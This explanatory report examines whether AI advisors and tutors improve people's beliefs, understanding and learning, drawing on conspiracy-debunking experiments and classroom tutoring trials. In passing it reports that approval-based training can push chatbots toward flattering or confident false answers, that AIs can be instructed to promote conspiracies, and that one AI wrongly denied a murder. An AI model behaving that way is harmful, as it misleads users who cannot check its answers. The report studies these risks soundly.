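# Can an AI Tutor or Advisor Help People See the World More Correctly? Epistemic Benefits and Risks

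## What is the claim that an AI could enlighten people?

The claim is that talking regularly with an AI that knows more than they do could give people more accurate beliefs and help them think better. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of the AI company OpenAI and then its chief scientist, expressed this hope in a March 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He imagined people becoming "more enlightened" by interacting with an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do nearly all the intellectual work that people can do. He said such a system would "help us see the world more correctly" and that people would "become better on the inside" as a result.

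Sutskever made the remark when Patel asked whether he would be satisfied living in an "AI retirement home" once AGI had arrived. He replied that it was hard to say where people would find meaning in such a world, and that AI could perhaps help them with that too. He compared it to talking with "the best meditation teacher in history". He offered no mechanism or evidence and introduced the idea as one thing he imagined, so it is fairer to read it as a hope than as a forecast. Patel nonetheless ended the video's full title with "Enlightenment" when he posted *Ilya Sutskever (OpenAI Chief Scientist)* on 27 March 2023.

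Shortly afterwards in the same conversation, Sutskever described a future he would find "very unexciting", in which a government announces that the AGI has said how society should be run, and society then has to be run that way. He would much rather people were "still free to make their own mistakes", suffered the consequences and developed morally on their own, with the AGI as a kind of safety net. This conflicts, more than he acknowledged, with his wish for an AGI that corrects how people see the world. If people listen to such an AGI, it will also spare them many of the mistakes he wants them to learn from.

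Sutskever returned to the problem in a second interview, Patel's *Ilya Sutskever* of November 2025. He imagined every person having an AI that earns money for them, advocates for their political interests and sends a short report on what it has done, to which the person replies "Great, keep it up." He said that person "is no longer a participant" and is in a precarious position. The only lasting remedy he could suggest, which he said he did not like, was for people to become part AI so that they would understand whatever the machine understood. The proposal is odd, but it rests on a sound distinction between having things go well on one's behalf and understanding what is going on.

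### What a chatbot is and where its advice comes from

Sutskever was talking about a future system. The AI that people can consult and researchers can test today is the large language model (LLM), the kind behind chatbots. Almost a billion people were using general-purpose AI by the start of 2026, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts.

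Developers build an LLM in two broad stages. In pre-training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or part of one) in an enormous body of text, and after each guess the training process adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve its predictions slightly. The resulting model can continue almost any text but does not yet behave like an assistant. Post-training turns it into one, and much of that work has relied on human approval. People compare alternative answers and choose the one they prefer, and developers use those choices to train a reward function, a program that scores new answers roughly as the people would have. The chatbot then produces many answers, and training shifts it towards the ones that score well. In September 2026, Anthropic, which develops the chatbot Claude, outlined a broadly similar process for its model Claude Fable 5.1, with training on internet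 text, other datasets and text from other models, followed by post-training towards a written statement of values. Paid workers still contribute what the company calls "preference selection".

Sutskever argued in 2023 that a model pre-trained to imitate what ordinary people write could still come to see the world more correctly than they do. He reasoned that predicting text very well requires understanding what produced it, including people's thoughts and feelings. A good enough model could then work out what a hypothetical person with "great insight, wisdom, and capability" would do. It is still a conjecture that models can surpass ordinary people's wisdom this way, but the argument has held up rather well for knowledge. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, leading systems were answering PhD-level science questions as well as specialists by early 2026.

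Post-training is the more worrying stage for anyone hoping that AI will enlighten people, because people sometimes approve of answers that are false. When someone prefers a confident or flattering answer to a correct one, their preference trains the model very slightly toward such answers. In mathematics and programming, developers can avoid this by grading the solution itself and training the model on the grade. They have no comparable check for advice on whether to leave a job or what to think about a war.

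Simple errors matter too. In 2023, Patel asked Sutskever what might make LLMs a disappointment. Sutskever said it would be reliability, if users still had to "look over the answers and double-check everything". He was talking about economic value, but reliability also matters for advice, because advice is most useful to the people least able to check it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still lists fabricated information and misleading advice as known failures.

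A chatbot can serve as a tutor or an advisor, but the two roles have different measures of success. An advisor helps someone decide what to believe or do, and succeeds if the belief is true or the decision is good, while a tutor succeeds if the learner can later manage without it. If a borrower asks whether to pay off a loan early, an advisor recommends yes or no, while a tutor gets the borrower to work out what the interest costs each month. *Can AI-Assisted Inquiry Enhance Students' Decision-Making Skills in Socio-Scientific Issues?* (2026) reports an experiment on teaching about climate change with an AI designed to prompt thinking rather than supply conclusions. The design was based on the premise, which was not a finding of the experiment, that finished answers can weaken students' sense of responsibility for deciding what counts as knowledge, and that an AI that questions them and asks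 for justification can strengthen it. Sutskever's meditation teacher would be a tutor, since nobody can meditate on a pupil's behalf, but a more correct view of the world sounds like something an advisor could simply provide.

### Seeing truly and thinking for oneself

Sutskever's use of "enlightened" is close to the religious one, in which an enlightened person sees things as they are. The word has another meaning in European philosophy. In his 1784 essay *An Answer to the Question: What Is Enlightenment?*, Immanuel Kant defined enlightenment as "man's emergence from his self-imposed immaturity", and immaturity as the inability to use one's understanding without guidance from another. His motto was *Sapere aude*, dare to know. He described an immature person who reasons, "I need not think, if only I can pay," and relies on a book for understanding, a pastor for conscience and a physician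 for diet.

Kant thought that laziness and cowardice keep people in this state, and that their guardians encourage it. In his metaphor, the guardians harness people to a go-cart, a frame that holds up a child who is learning to walk, and then warn them how dangerous it would be to walk alone. Kant thought the danger was small, because people would learn to walk after falling a few times. Sutskever's wish that people stay free to make their own mistakes is very close to Kant's view.

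Kant's definition leaves room for advice, because he is criticizing people who could use their own understanding but have stopped. He calls immaturity self-imposed only when it comes from a lack of courage or resolve, not a lack of understanding. A patient who cannot read a scan does nothing shameful by trusting a radiologist, and believing a good authority can be entirely reasonable.

Someone who asked a flawless advisor about everything and believed whatever it said would have true beliefs on every matter they raised. They would be enlightened in Sutskever's sense, at least as far as seeing correctly goes, though they might not have become better on the inside. They would not be enlightened in Kant's sense, because they would rely on the advisor to think for them, as Kant's unenlightened person relies on a book, a pastor and a physician. Conversely, a person who reasons through every question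 alone can be enlightened in Kant's sense and still get many answers wrong. So even a well-run experiment showing that an AI corrects false beliefs cannot settle whether the AI enlightens people in Kant's sense.

The question of why it matters how people come by a true belief, so long as it is true, is about 2,400 years old. In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates compares a guide who knows the road to the town of Larisa with one who has never been there but has the right opinion about which road it is. Both get their travellers to Larisa, so Socrates concludes that true opinion is as good as knowledge for the purposes of action. Meno then wonders why people prize knowledge more. Socrates replies by comparing true opinions to the statues of the legendary sculptor Daedalus, which would run away unless somebody fastened them. True opinions do good while they stay, but they soon leave unless one "makes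 them fast with causal reasoning", in W.R.M. Lamb's 1924 translation. In a plainer, more modern translation, which the philosopher Sally Haslanger gave her students in *Text Analysis Presentation*, a belief is tied down by "an account of the reason why".

Suppose a chatbot tells someone that the tilt of the Earth's axis, not the Earth's distance from the Sun, causes the seasons. A week later, a friend points out that it is always warmer nearer a fire, and the person starts to doubt what the chatbot said. Someone who understood the reason could answer that the Earth is closest to the Sun in early January, when it is winter in the Northern Hemisphere and summer in Australia.

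A decent defence of the AI is that losing right opinions matters less if a person can look them up again in seconds, and Socrates himself grants that someone who always has the right opinion will always be right. But this requires an advisor that is always available and always correct, and the user has no way of noticing when it is wrong. The defence also doesn't show that the user could teach others. Socrates says that statesmen such as Themistocles, who governed by good opinion without knowledge, could not make other people like themselves. Similarly, a parent who has only the chatbot's conclusion about the seasons can repeat it to a child but can't explain it when the child asks why.

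### Four outcomes to keep apart

"Seeing the world more correctly" is too broad to test because it covers at least four outcomes, and an AI could improve one while harming another.

| Outcome | What it means | How researchers can test it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | How closely a person's beliefs match the facts | Ask questions with known answers |
| Understanding | Grasping why something is so, well enough to explain it and apply it to new cases | Ask for an explanation, or set an unfamiliar problem |
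| Unaided ability | What a person can do without the AI | Take the AI away and set a similar task |
| Variety of belief | How much the members of a population differ in what they believe and how they reason | Compare many people's answers with one another |

Calibration is the match between a person's confidence and their accuracy. If someone is well calibrated, 70% of the claims they hold with 70% confidence turn out to be true. An advisor could make someone right more often but also far too confident.

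Unlike the others, variety belongs to a population rather than to any one person. Its value is also less obvious, since some of the variety in what people believe is just error. Kant still gives a reason to want it. He thought that individuals would struggle to escape immaturity by themselves, but that a public free to argue openly would almost inevitably enlighten itself, because a few people always think independently and spread the habit. He also held that no generation may bind the next to an unalterable creed, because later people could then never rid themselves of its errors. A society that takes all its answers from one advisor hasn't bound itself to a creed, but it may still have too few people in a position to notice a mistake.

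An AI advisor can help people answer more accurately while they use it without making them more accurate on their own later. In an invented example, someone answers 20 factual questions about nutrition alone and gets 11 right. With an AI advisor, they get 18 right out of 20 new questions of the same difficulty. A week later, they answer a third set without the advisor and get 10 right.

With the advisor, this person's accuracy rose from 55% to 90%, a useful gain if they had real decisions to make that day. Their unaided ability did not improve, but the drop in their score doesn't establish that it declined. Luck alone can easily move a score out of 20 by two or three, so only the same drop across many people would be convincing. The test didn't measure their understanding, since no question asked for an explanation. One person's scores also can't show how the advisor affects the variety of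 answers across people. If a thousand people used it and all scored 18, they might all miss the same two questions, whereas before the advice they made different mistakes and somebody got each question right.

Sutskever spoke of people *becoming* more enlightened, which suggests a change that stays with the person. If so, the score of 10 matters more to his claim than the 18. A defender of AI advice could object that drivers keep their glasses on for an eyesight test, so people who always have an AI available should be tested with it. That seems right to the extent that the AI is as dependable as a pair of glasses. But a person who gets half the questions wrong alone is badly placed to notice when the AI's advice is wrong.

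### How AI could make things worse

*AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper et al., June 2026), a survey with thirty authors, collects the emerging evidence on how AI could damage people's collective ability to form accurate beliefs and reason well. "Epistemic" means relating to belief, knowledge and understanding. The survey describes three main mechanisms, which correspond fairly well to the four outcomes.

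Persuasion and manipulation threaten accuracy most directly. A political campaign or a fraudster may use AI deliberately to change minds, and a chatbot may mislead accidentally by agreeing with a user who is mistaken. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded that, in experiments, AI-generated content can match human writing at changing beliefs, while real-world manipulation was documented but not yet widespread.

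Cognitive offloading, which means handing mental work to an outside tool, may affect how well people understand things and what they can do unaided. People have long done it with notebooks and calculators, but Yang and colleagues argue that AI allows a qualitatively different kind. A calculator does the arithmetic once someone has decided what to calculate, while a chatbot can also frame the problem, weigh the reasons and write up the conclusion. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports only "early evidence" that relying on AI weakens critical thinking and encourages people to trust AI's output without enough scrutiny.

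People absorb what an AI tells them and write accordingly, developers train new models on what people write, and AI systems increasingly read one another's output. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) gives the example of an AI that reports the news, which other AI systems then take in and spread. Yang and colleagues conclude that such feedback loops already drive homogenisation, a loss of variety in what a population believes or how it reasons, and that they may also lead to fragmentation. Both can happen at once, since people can grow more alike within each group while the groups drift apart.

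In their survey, Yang and colleagues expect the mechanisms to strengthen one another. People who have lost the habit of checking are easier to mislead, and what they then write becomes material for the next model. Yang and colleagues also think that AI could be "an unprecedented lever for improving epistemics", but that "this will not happen by default". The default is presumably something like the present arrangement, in which companies train chatbots partly on approval and offer them to people who mostly want a quick answer. Companies have little incentive under that arrangement to leave their users better able to think, which may be why the survey proposes remedies that go beyond the design of the systems to institutions and commercial incentives.

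## Do conversations with an AI make people's beliefs more accurate?

Conversations with an AI can make people's beliefs more accurate, at least when a belief is false and the AI has good evidence against it. Most of the best evidence for this comes from experiments on conspiracy theories. Many psychologists have argued that facts do little to change these beliefs because people hold them to meet a need, such as for certainty or control. If an AI can change these beliefs with facts, it could plausibly correct more ordinary mistakes too.

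### The 2024 experiments

In September 2024, *Science* published Costello, Pennycook and Rand's *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. The researchers suspected that earlier debunking had failed because it was too general. Committed believers often know a lot about their theory, though much of it is wrong, and two people who believe the same theory may have different reasons. An LLM can respond to the particular reasons each person gives, which a leaflet can't do.

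Participants began by describing a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had persuaded them. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, condensed each description into a short statement, which the participant rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers dropped anyone who rated their statement below 50 and randomly assigned the rest to discuss either the theory or an unrelated topic with the AI. For the theory group, they gave the AI each person's reasons and rating and told it to persuade the person that the theory was unsupported. The conversations had three rounds and took 8.4 minutes on average. Afterward, everyone rated their statement again. Participants knew throughout that they were talking to an AI.

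In the first of two experiments, belief fell by about 21% among people who discussed their theory and by 1% among the others. The gap was 16.8 points on the 100-point scale, or 1.15 standard deviations (SD). Researchers use SDs to compare effects across studies, and usually call 0.2 small and 0.8 large. More than a quarter of the people who discussed their theory ended below 50, on the "false" side of the scale, compared with 2.4% of the others. In the second experiment, the gap was 12.3 points. Belief fell less, by about 6 points, among people who rated the theory extremely important to their worldview.

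When the researchers contacted people from the first experiment again after ten days and after two months, belief had not risen again. The effect held even if everyone who failed to reply was assumed to have returned to their original view. This persistence is more impressive than the size of the initial drop, because someone who lowered their rating just to be agreeable would have little reason to do so again two months later.

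### Errors in the data

The paper won a prize in February 2026 from the American Association for the Advancement of Science, which publishes *Science*. In June, the journal issued an expression of concern, which alerts readers to a possible problem while the editors look into it. The notice, Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, described two faults that the researchers had reported. The paper's screening rules did not match those in the published analysis code, and an error in merging code had left extra, spliced rows in the public dataset. Both faults made some of the paper's exact figures hard to reproduce.

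Costello and his co-authors reanalysed the raw data and told *Science* that the results matched the originals in direction, statistical significance and substantive size. Costello said that none of the findings or conclusions would change, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, but the journal was still evaluating the new analysis. Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist, told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments at Dartmouth College. These replications are more reassuring than the reanalysis because they used new participants, so an error in the original dataset could not affect them.

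On 29 September 2026, Costello, Pennycook and Rand posted corrected data, with 748 people in the first experiment and 1,346 in the second after screening. The main analyses now include 2,044 people with complete ratings, whereas the original abstract counted 2,190. The revised abstract still gives a fall of about 20% that lasts two months. The researchers have prepared corrected figures and replacement supplementary material, but it is unclear whether *Science* has published a formal correction. The exact numbers from 2024 are best treated as approximate. The errors give much less reason to doubt the effect itself, which later experiments have found repeatedly.

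### What changes people's minds

An AI could change people's beliefs without teaching them anything. People might defer to it because it seems neutral, warm to it because it listens patiently, or give in to the amount of text it produces. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) tested such explanations by changing one feature of the conversation at a time. The researchers randomly assigned 1,290 people who believed conspiracy theories to eight versions of the experiment.

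| Version | Average fall in belief (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Close copy of the 2024 conversation | 10.9 |
| Participants learn beforehand that the AI will try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Participants expect a debate with the AI | 11.9 |
| Researchers tell the AI to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| Researchers tell the AI to be as brief as it can while still persuading | 13.8 |
| Researchers tell the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |
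| The rated statement leaves out the person's own evidence | 13.3 |
| Participants rate their belief before setting out their evidence | 10.3 |

Only the ban on evidence clearly weakened the effect. Under the ban, the AI still said that the theory was false, but it relied on stories, analogies and appeals to feeling, such as asking people to think about the first responders on 9/11. It made fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions. The remaining fall of 3.8 points may be partly due to regression to the mean, because people selected for giving a high rating tend to give a slightly lower one next time, whatever happens in between. An earlier version of the paper, *Just the facts*, with 1,297 participants, reported no effect without evidence, which now looks slightly too strong.

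The other features may still matter a little, because the experiment could not reliably detect differences smaller than about 6 or 7 points, which is more than half of the full effect. The ban on evidence removed several things at once, including sources and precise detail, so we can't tell which of them people found convincing. Most participants who changed their minds mentioned facts and logic when asked why.

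In a second experiment, with 903 people and the newer model GPT-5.2, a full conversation lowered belief by 14.6 points and a conversation about something irrelevant lowered it by 1.4. A third group read one message from the AI that addressed their particular reasons, and their belief fell by 11.8 points. The researchers estimate that the single message had about 79% of the full conversation's effect, so the back-and-forth contributed fairly little. Costello and colleagues suggest that people might be similarly effective if they could supply comparable evidence, but few people could do that for any theory a stranger might bring up.

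When the researchers pooled three experiments, people who trusted AI more changed their minds more, but even among people with fairly low trust, the conversation lowered belief by about 11 points relative to the comparison group. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) told some of their 955 participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to a human expert, but the label made no significant difference. In the same study, the AI also reduced unfounded beliefs that didn't involve a conspiracy.

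*Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026), by a separate team in the Netherlands and Germany, went further and concluded that chatbots succeed despite people's awareness that they are AI, not because of it. These findings support the hopeful view because they suggest that the AI works mainly by giving people relevant reasons.

### Old prejudices and breaking news

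Conversations with an AI can reduce belief even in antisemitic conspiracy theories, which may be harder to counter with facts because they are centuries old and bound up with hostility to Jews. In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues recruited 1,224 Americans who endorsed at least one. A conversation with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet lowered belief by 13.1 points more than a conversation about working from home did, and by 9.3 points more than a notice telling people that their belief was a dangerous conspiracy theory. The notice made it obvious which answer the researchers would prefer, yet people mostly kept their beliefs, so a desire to give that answer probably doesn't explain the whole effect of the AI conversation.

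The participants' reasons varied so much that no prepared list of rebuttals could cover them all. Of the claims they made for the Great Replacement theory, which alleges a plot to replace white Christians, 60% were each made by only one participant.

The change faded more than in the 2024 paper. Rabb and colleagues estimate that 49% of the effect remained about five weeks later. Much of the apparent fading occurred because belief in the comparison group also fell on its own. Among people who had discussed their theory with the AI, average belief fell from 82 before the conversation to 67 just after it, then rose to 70 at the follow-up. The conversation worked less well on the most antisemitic participants. It improved attitudes to Jews among the 266 people who had started with an unfavourable view, but not across the whole sample.

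An AI can draw on decades of investigations when discussing the Moon landing, but it has little evidence to use a week after a shooting. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, ran one experiment within days of the attempt to kill Donald Trump in July 2024 and another within days of the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. In both, talking with an AI lowered belief in conspiracy theories by about 7 points compared with an irrelevant conversation. It also lowered belief by about 6 points more than a list of 15 checked facts did.

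The public knew almost nothing about the first gunman's motives. In conversations about that shooting, the AI relied less on factual rebuttal than it does with older theories, and more on advising people to wait for evidence and use credible sources. The advice is sensible, but it is hard to say whether it made people's beliefs more accurate. Costello and colleagues acknowledge that some unfolding events may turn out to be real conspiracies. Some degree of belief in a theory about such a recent shooting may therefore be justified.

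In 34 of the roughly 1,000 debunking conversations about Kirk, the AI also wrongly denied that anyone had murdered him. A user who believed this would have ended the conversation with a less accurate picture of the event than they started with.

There is only weak evidence that correcting people's belief in one theory makes them more sceptical of the next. Two months after the Trump experiment, people who had talked with the AI were less inclined to think that the truth about a second attempt on Trump's life would stay hidden. But the conversations about Kirk had no detectable effect on people's beliefs about a later attack on a Michigan church.

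### When nobody tells the AI which side to take

In all these experiments, the researchers told the AI what to argue. When an ordinary user asks about a claim, the AI has to work out for itself whether it is true. Two tests from August 2026 give different impressions of how well AIs do this. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports on one, in which the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, put false stories from China, Iran and Russia to chatbots and search engines. Popular chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were better than search engines at not spreading them uncritically. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse.

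The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) got worse results when its staff asked several models about fake content and false claims then circulating online. Multiple models gave them misinformation, some even after Full Fact had published its own article on the claim. The two tests' results may differ largely because they used different claims, so neither test supports a general figure for how often chatbots answer such questions correctly.

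Even a correct answer helps only if the user believes it. In *Countering climate misinformation with large language models*, Wang (2026) had American adults use ChatGPT to check claims about the climate. Differences between participants explained most of the variation in how credible they found what they read, and those who already accepted the scientific consensus gave higher ratings. This suggests that the people with the most to learn may be the least inclined to trust the answer.

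*Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that a chatbot becomes less able to correct misconceptions when people come to see it as politically biased. The stronger of the experiment's two treatments also made people 0.20 SD less willing to let an AI challenge their opinions again.

People can also trust a chatbot for poor reasons. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, described an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in which a more conversational style made people trust a chatbot more, even when its information was "ridiculously wrong". In *Just the Facts*, by contrast, a friendly manner did little to change firm beliefs. Both results could easily be right, because people with a firm belief and a list of reasons can test the AI's arguments against them, while people with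 no view may have little to go on except how the chatbot sounds.

### From weaker belief to greater accuracy

Becoming less confident in a theory makes someone more accurate only if the theory is false. A standard score for a belief, treated as a probability, is the square of its distance from the truth (1 for a true claim, 0 for a false one), so lower scores are better. In the second experiment in *Just the Facts*, the conversation lowered average belief from about 80% to about 66%. For a person whose belief fell by that amount, the score would improve from 0.64 to 0.44 if the theory were false and worsen from 0.04 to 0.12 if it were true. Over many theories, the same drop would improve the average score as long as fewer than 73% of them (the midpoint between 66% and 80%) were true.

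Conspiracy theories are presumably wrong often enough that an AI could argue against every one of them, without being able to tell the true ones from the false, and still leave confident believers more accurate on average. Much of the gain in accuracy in the experiments therefore came from the researchers' decision to pick a kind of belief that is usually wrong and tell the AI to oppose it. The same instruction would do harm on a subject where people's confident beliefs are mostly right. A different instruction can also reverse the effect. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* that LLMs can raise belief in conspiracy theories when researchers tell them to.

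An average belief rating of 66% is also still too high for a false theory. In that experiment, 23% of the people who began above the midpoint ended below it, so most participants became less sure of their theory without rejecting it. The measure is limited because it records only how strongly people say they believe one statement. A participant could lower their rating by 15 points and still be unable to explain what was wrong with the theory.

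Much of this evidence comes from one group of researchers. *Human-AI dialogue research*, by Rand, Pennycook and Costello, lists 16 of their team's papers, including the 2024 paper and the follow-ups on facts, human experts, antisemitism and breaking news. Nyhan's experiments and the Dutch-German work make it unlikely that the effect is specific to that team's methods. But a review of the wider literature, *The Promise and Limits of Conversational Agents for Misinformation Correction*, covers 15 randomised experiments and describes its findings as fragmented. The believers in the debunking experiments had already agreed to answer questions, unlike believers in ordinary life. Rabb and colleagues call getting people to talk to the chatbot a central challenge.

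A fairer test of Sutskever's general claim would mix questions that people get right with questions they get wrong, leave the AI to work out which are which, and then check people's answers against the facts. It would count the true beliefs the AI talked people out of as well as the false ones. It would also compare the AI with an ordinary web search, since people without a chatbot can still look things up.

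Forecasting would be an even stricter test. Nobody knows the answer when the AI gives its advice, so nobody can tell it which side is right, and later events show who was correct. Forecasting would also show whether the advice still helps people who are more accurate than the AI. A poor forecaster could improve by adopting the AI's prediction. Someone better than the AI would do worse that way, but might still gain by averaging the two predictions if the AI tended to make different mistakes from their own.

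## Do AI tutors leave people understanding more?

AI tutors can help students learn more, and in a single session an AI can teach about as much as a human tutor. Over months of ordinary schooling the gains have usually been smaller, perhaps because many students hardly talk to the tutor. How much students understand afterwards is less clear, because most trials test only whether they can solve problems like the ones they practised. Those trials still come closer to measuring understanding than the conspiracy experiments, which mainly measured belief.

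### What a tutor provides

A human tutor can respond to one student's mistakes in ways that a teacher with a full class can't. Suppose a student adds 1/2 and 1/3 and gets 2/5. A busy teacher may only have time to mark it wrong. A tutor can ask how the student got the answer, discover that they added the numerators and denominators separately, and point out that 2/5 is less than the 1/2 they started with. The tutor can then wait until the student understands before choosing a next problem that is neither too easy nor too hard.

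In 1984 the educational psychologist Benjamin Bloom claimed that one-to-one tutoring could raise achievement by two standard deviations, or "two sigma", enough to lift an average student above about 98% of their peers. His claim still inspires people who build AI tutors. In Education Next's *Two-Sigma Tutoring*, Paul von Hippel pointed out that the intervention behind the claim included more than tutoring and that nobody has replicated the effect. In randomised evaluations, tutoring programmes raise achievement by roughly 0.3 standard deviations on average, according to Oreopoulos and Low (2026) in *One Click Away*. That would move an average student to about the 62nd percentile, which is one of the largest effects of any schooling programme. But intensive tutoring often costs several thousand dollars per student per year, so few schools can offer much of it.

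Before LLMs existed, teaching software could set the pace and difficulty of practice, and in experiments it typically raised maths scores by 0.05 to 0.20 SD. But its hints came from a fixed set, so it could not discuss an answer such as 2/5 with the pupil who wrote it. An LLM can do this at almost no cost per reply.

LLM tutors are less impressive at tracking what a student knows. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) examined 88 studies of such tutors. The system explicitly estimated the learner's knowledge in only 20 of them, and in 14 it used that estimate to choose what to do next. Only 34 studies measured any result for the learner or the task, and there was even less evidence on whether learning lasts or carries over to new problems.

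### An hour with an AI tutor

*StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) compared AI and human tutors on questions in the style of the GRE, an admissions test for American graduate schools. The 2,383 participants first took a 27-question test in either maths or verbal reasoning. They then spent an hour with an expert human tutor on a video call, with an AI in a text chat, or watching videos unrelated to the exam. Finally, they took a second test without help, with new questions that neither the human tutors nor the AIs had seen.

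Scores rose by about 6 percentage points more with an AI tutor than with no tutoring, or one and a half to two extra correct answers. Human tutors beat the AIs by 0.6 points, a gap small enough to count as equivalent under the researchers' criterion. The researchers could establish equivalence for maths but not for verbal reasoning, where human tutors produced the highest average gain. The AI result is an average across 13 tutors of varying quality. One of them matched the human tutors and cost about 7 cents a session, while a human tutor costs around $75 an hour.

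This is strong evidence that an AI can teach, but the people without a tutor didn't study during that hour, so the trial can't show that an hour with an AI is better than an hour with a good textbook. The second test also came straight after the tutoring, and students forget much of what they learn in a one-hour session.

Two trials in British schools compared AI tutoring with other ways of helping a pupil who has just made a mistake. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (Google's LearnLM team and Eedi, 2025) reports the smaller trial, which involved 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 using Eedi's maths platform. After a wrong answer, a pupil got a prewritten hint, a chat with a human tutor, or a chat with LearnLM, a Google model adapted for teaching. A human tutor checked every message LearnLM drafted before the pupil saw it.

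After help from LearnLM, pupils answered the first question on the next topic correctly 66.2% of the time, compared with 60.7% after help from a human tutor alone and 56.2% after a hint. The estimated advantage of LearnLM over the human tutor ranged from −1.4 to 12.4 points, so there may have been none. The supervising tutors approved about three-quarters of LearnLM's messages with at most trivial edits. Their most common reason for stepping in was to adjust the pace before the pupil got exasperated. One tutor described pupils who had the right answer and wanted to move on, while LearnLM kept prompting them to explain why it was right. LearnLM might have been less effective without a human checking its messages.

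The 74's *5 things you should know about new AI tutor study* (2026) describes the trial that Eedi and Google DeepMind ran next, with 1,179 pupils in ten schools between April and July 2026. Pupils practised on the platform for one class period a week, and tutors again approved the AI's contributions. Pupils tutored by the AI or a human got 56% to 58% of similar follow-up questions right, compared with 43% for those who had the platform's standard help. The AI no longer had a clear advantage over human tutors.

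After ten weeks, however, neither kind of tutoring had raised scores on Star Maths, a broad standardised test. Brazão (2026) had registered that test as the primary outcome of the trial reported in *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics*, so this result should count most. But the pupils had little tutoring, since ten weekly sessions of about half an hour add up to roughly five hours, and they spent only part of that time with a tutor. According to The 74, tutored pupils probably covered fewer topics in more depth, which would not raise their scores on a broad test. That explanation holds only if the pupils came to understand those topics more deeply, and success on similar questions is weak evidence that they did.

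### Months in a classroom

Oreopoulos and Low ran what they believe is the largest and longest experiment on AI tutoring in public schools, covering 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee, over two school years. Within each school, they randomly chose which grades would use the practice platform Khan Academy with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, which gives students guiding questions rather than answers. The students were behind in maths and used the platform in remedial sessions they already had to attend. The other grades had their usual remedial teaching, which often included practice software without a conversational AI.

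The programme raised maths scores by about 0.06 SD per school year, and by about 0.08 SD in the second year, when students practised more. At roughly $15 per student per year, even a small gain is good value. It is less clear that the AI contributed much. Earlier research on Khan Academy without Khanmigo found gains of 0.005 SD per hour of practice on average, and up to 0.009 SD in classes that used the time well. The gain in Tennessee was within that range, at about 0.007 SD per hour. The trial had no group that used Khan Academy without Khanmigo, so it can't rule out some benefit from the tutor, but practice on Khan Academy alone could explain the gain.

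The reason may be that students rarely used Khanmigo to work through their mistakes. In the second year, 96% of the students whose records the researchers could match sent it at least one message, but the typical student contacted it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Only about one message in seven contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Most of the rest were bare answers to Khanmigo's questions, clicks on suggested prompts, or replies such as "idk". Khan Academy's leaders have since acknowledged that many students struggled to formulate the questions that a conversational tutor needs. People often can't say what they don't understand, and a good human tutor helps without waiting for them to say it.

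Researchers call low use the "five-percent problem" because only about 5% of students use a typical educational product as its makers recommend (Barshay, 2026, *Same researcher, opposite results*). *Access is Not Enough* (2026) reports two trials of an AI reading platform in elementary schools. Nearly half of the pupils left to use it independently never used it, although their schools had set aside time for it.

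Students used the AI much more in Sierra Leone, where teachers built whole lessons around it. Google's LearnLM team and Fab AI (2026), in *Teaching with Gemini*, randomly assigned 48 maths classrooms, with 1,763 students, either to continue as normal or to use Gemini's Guided Learning feature in half of their lessons for eight weeks. The teacher introduced the topic, had students work on it in pairs with Gemini, led a class discussion and summed up. In the Gemini classrooms, 69% of students reached the target of 12 hours. Those classrooms gained 0.258 SD more than the others, with an uncertainty range of 0.03 to 0.49, on maths tests that an outside company wrote and administered.

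Ghahramani (2026), in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*, described this gain as roughly 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress. This implies that students in such countries typically gain only 0.15 to 0.2 SD in a year, so the comparison is less dramatic than it sounds. The trial tested pair work, discussion, devices and AI together, so it can't show how much each contributed.

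Students who started with stronger mathematical skills benefited more, with the effect growing by 0.195 SD for each extra SD of initial skill. On that estimate, a student one SD above average would gain about 0.45 SD, and a student one SD below average only about 0.06 SD. An AI that mainly helps people who already know a lot could raise the average while leaving the least informed further behind.

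A trial at the University of Maryland even found harm. In *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues (2026) studied 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors. Half of the instructors added an AI tutor to their courses. Compared with students in sections of the same course without the tutor, students with access to it got final grades 0.37 SD lower and took part in the course's online activities 0.90 SD less. Liu and colleagues suggest the tutor may have displaced activities that were already helping students learn. With so few instructors, differences in how they taught and graded could account for some of the gap in grades, but the fall in participation is large enough to take seriously.

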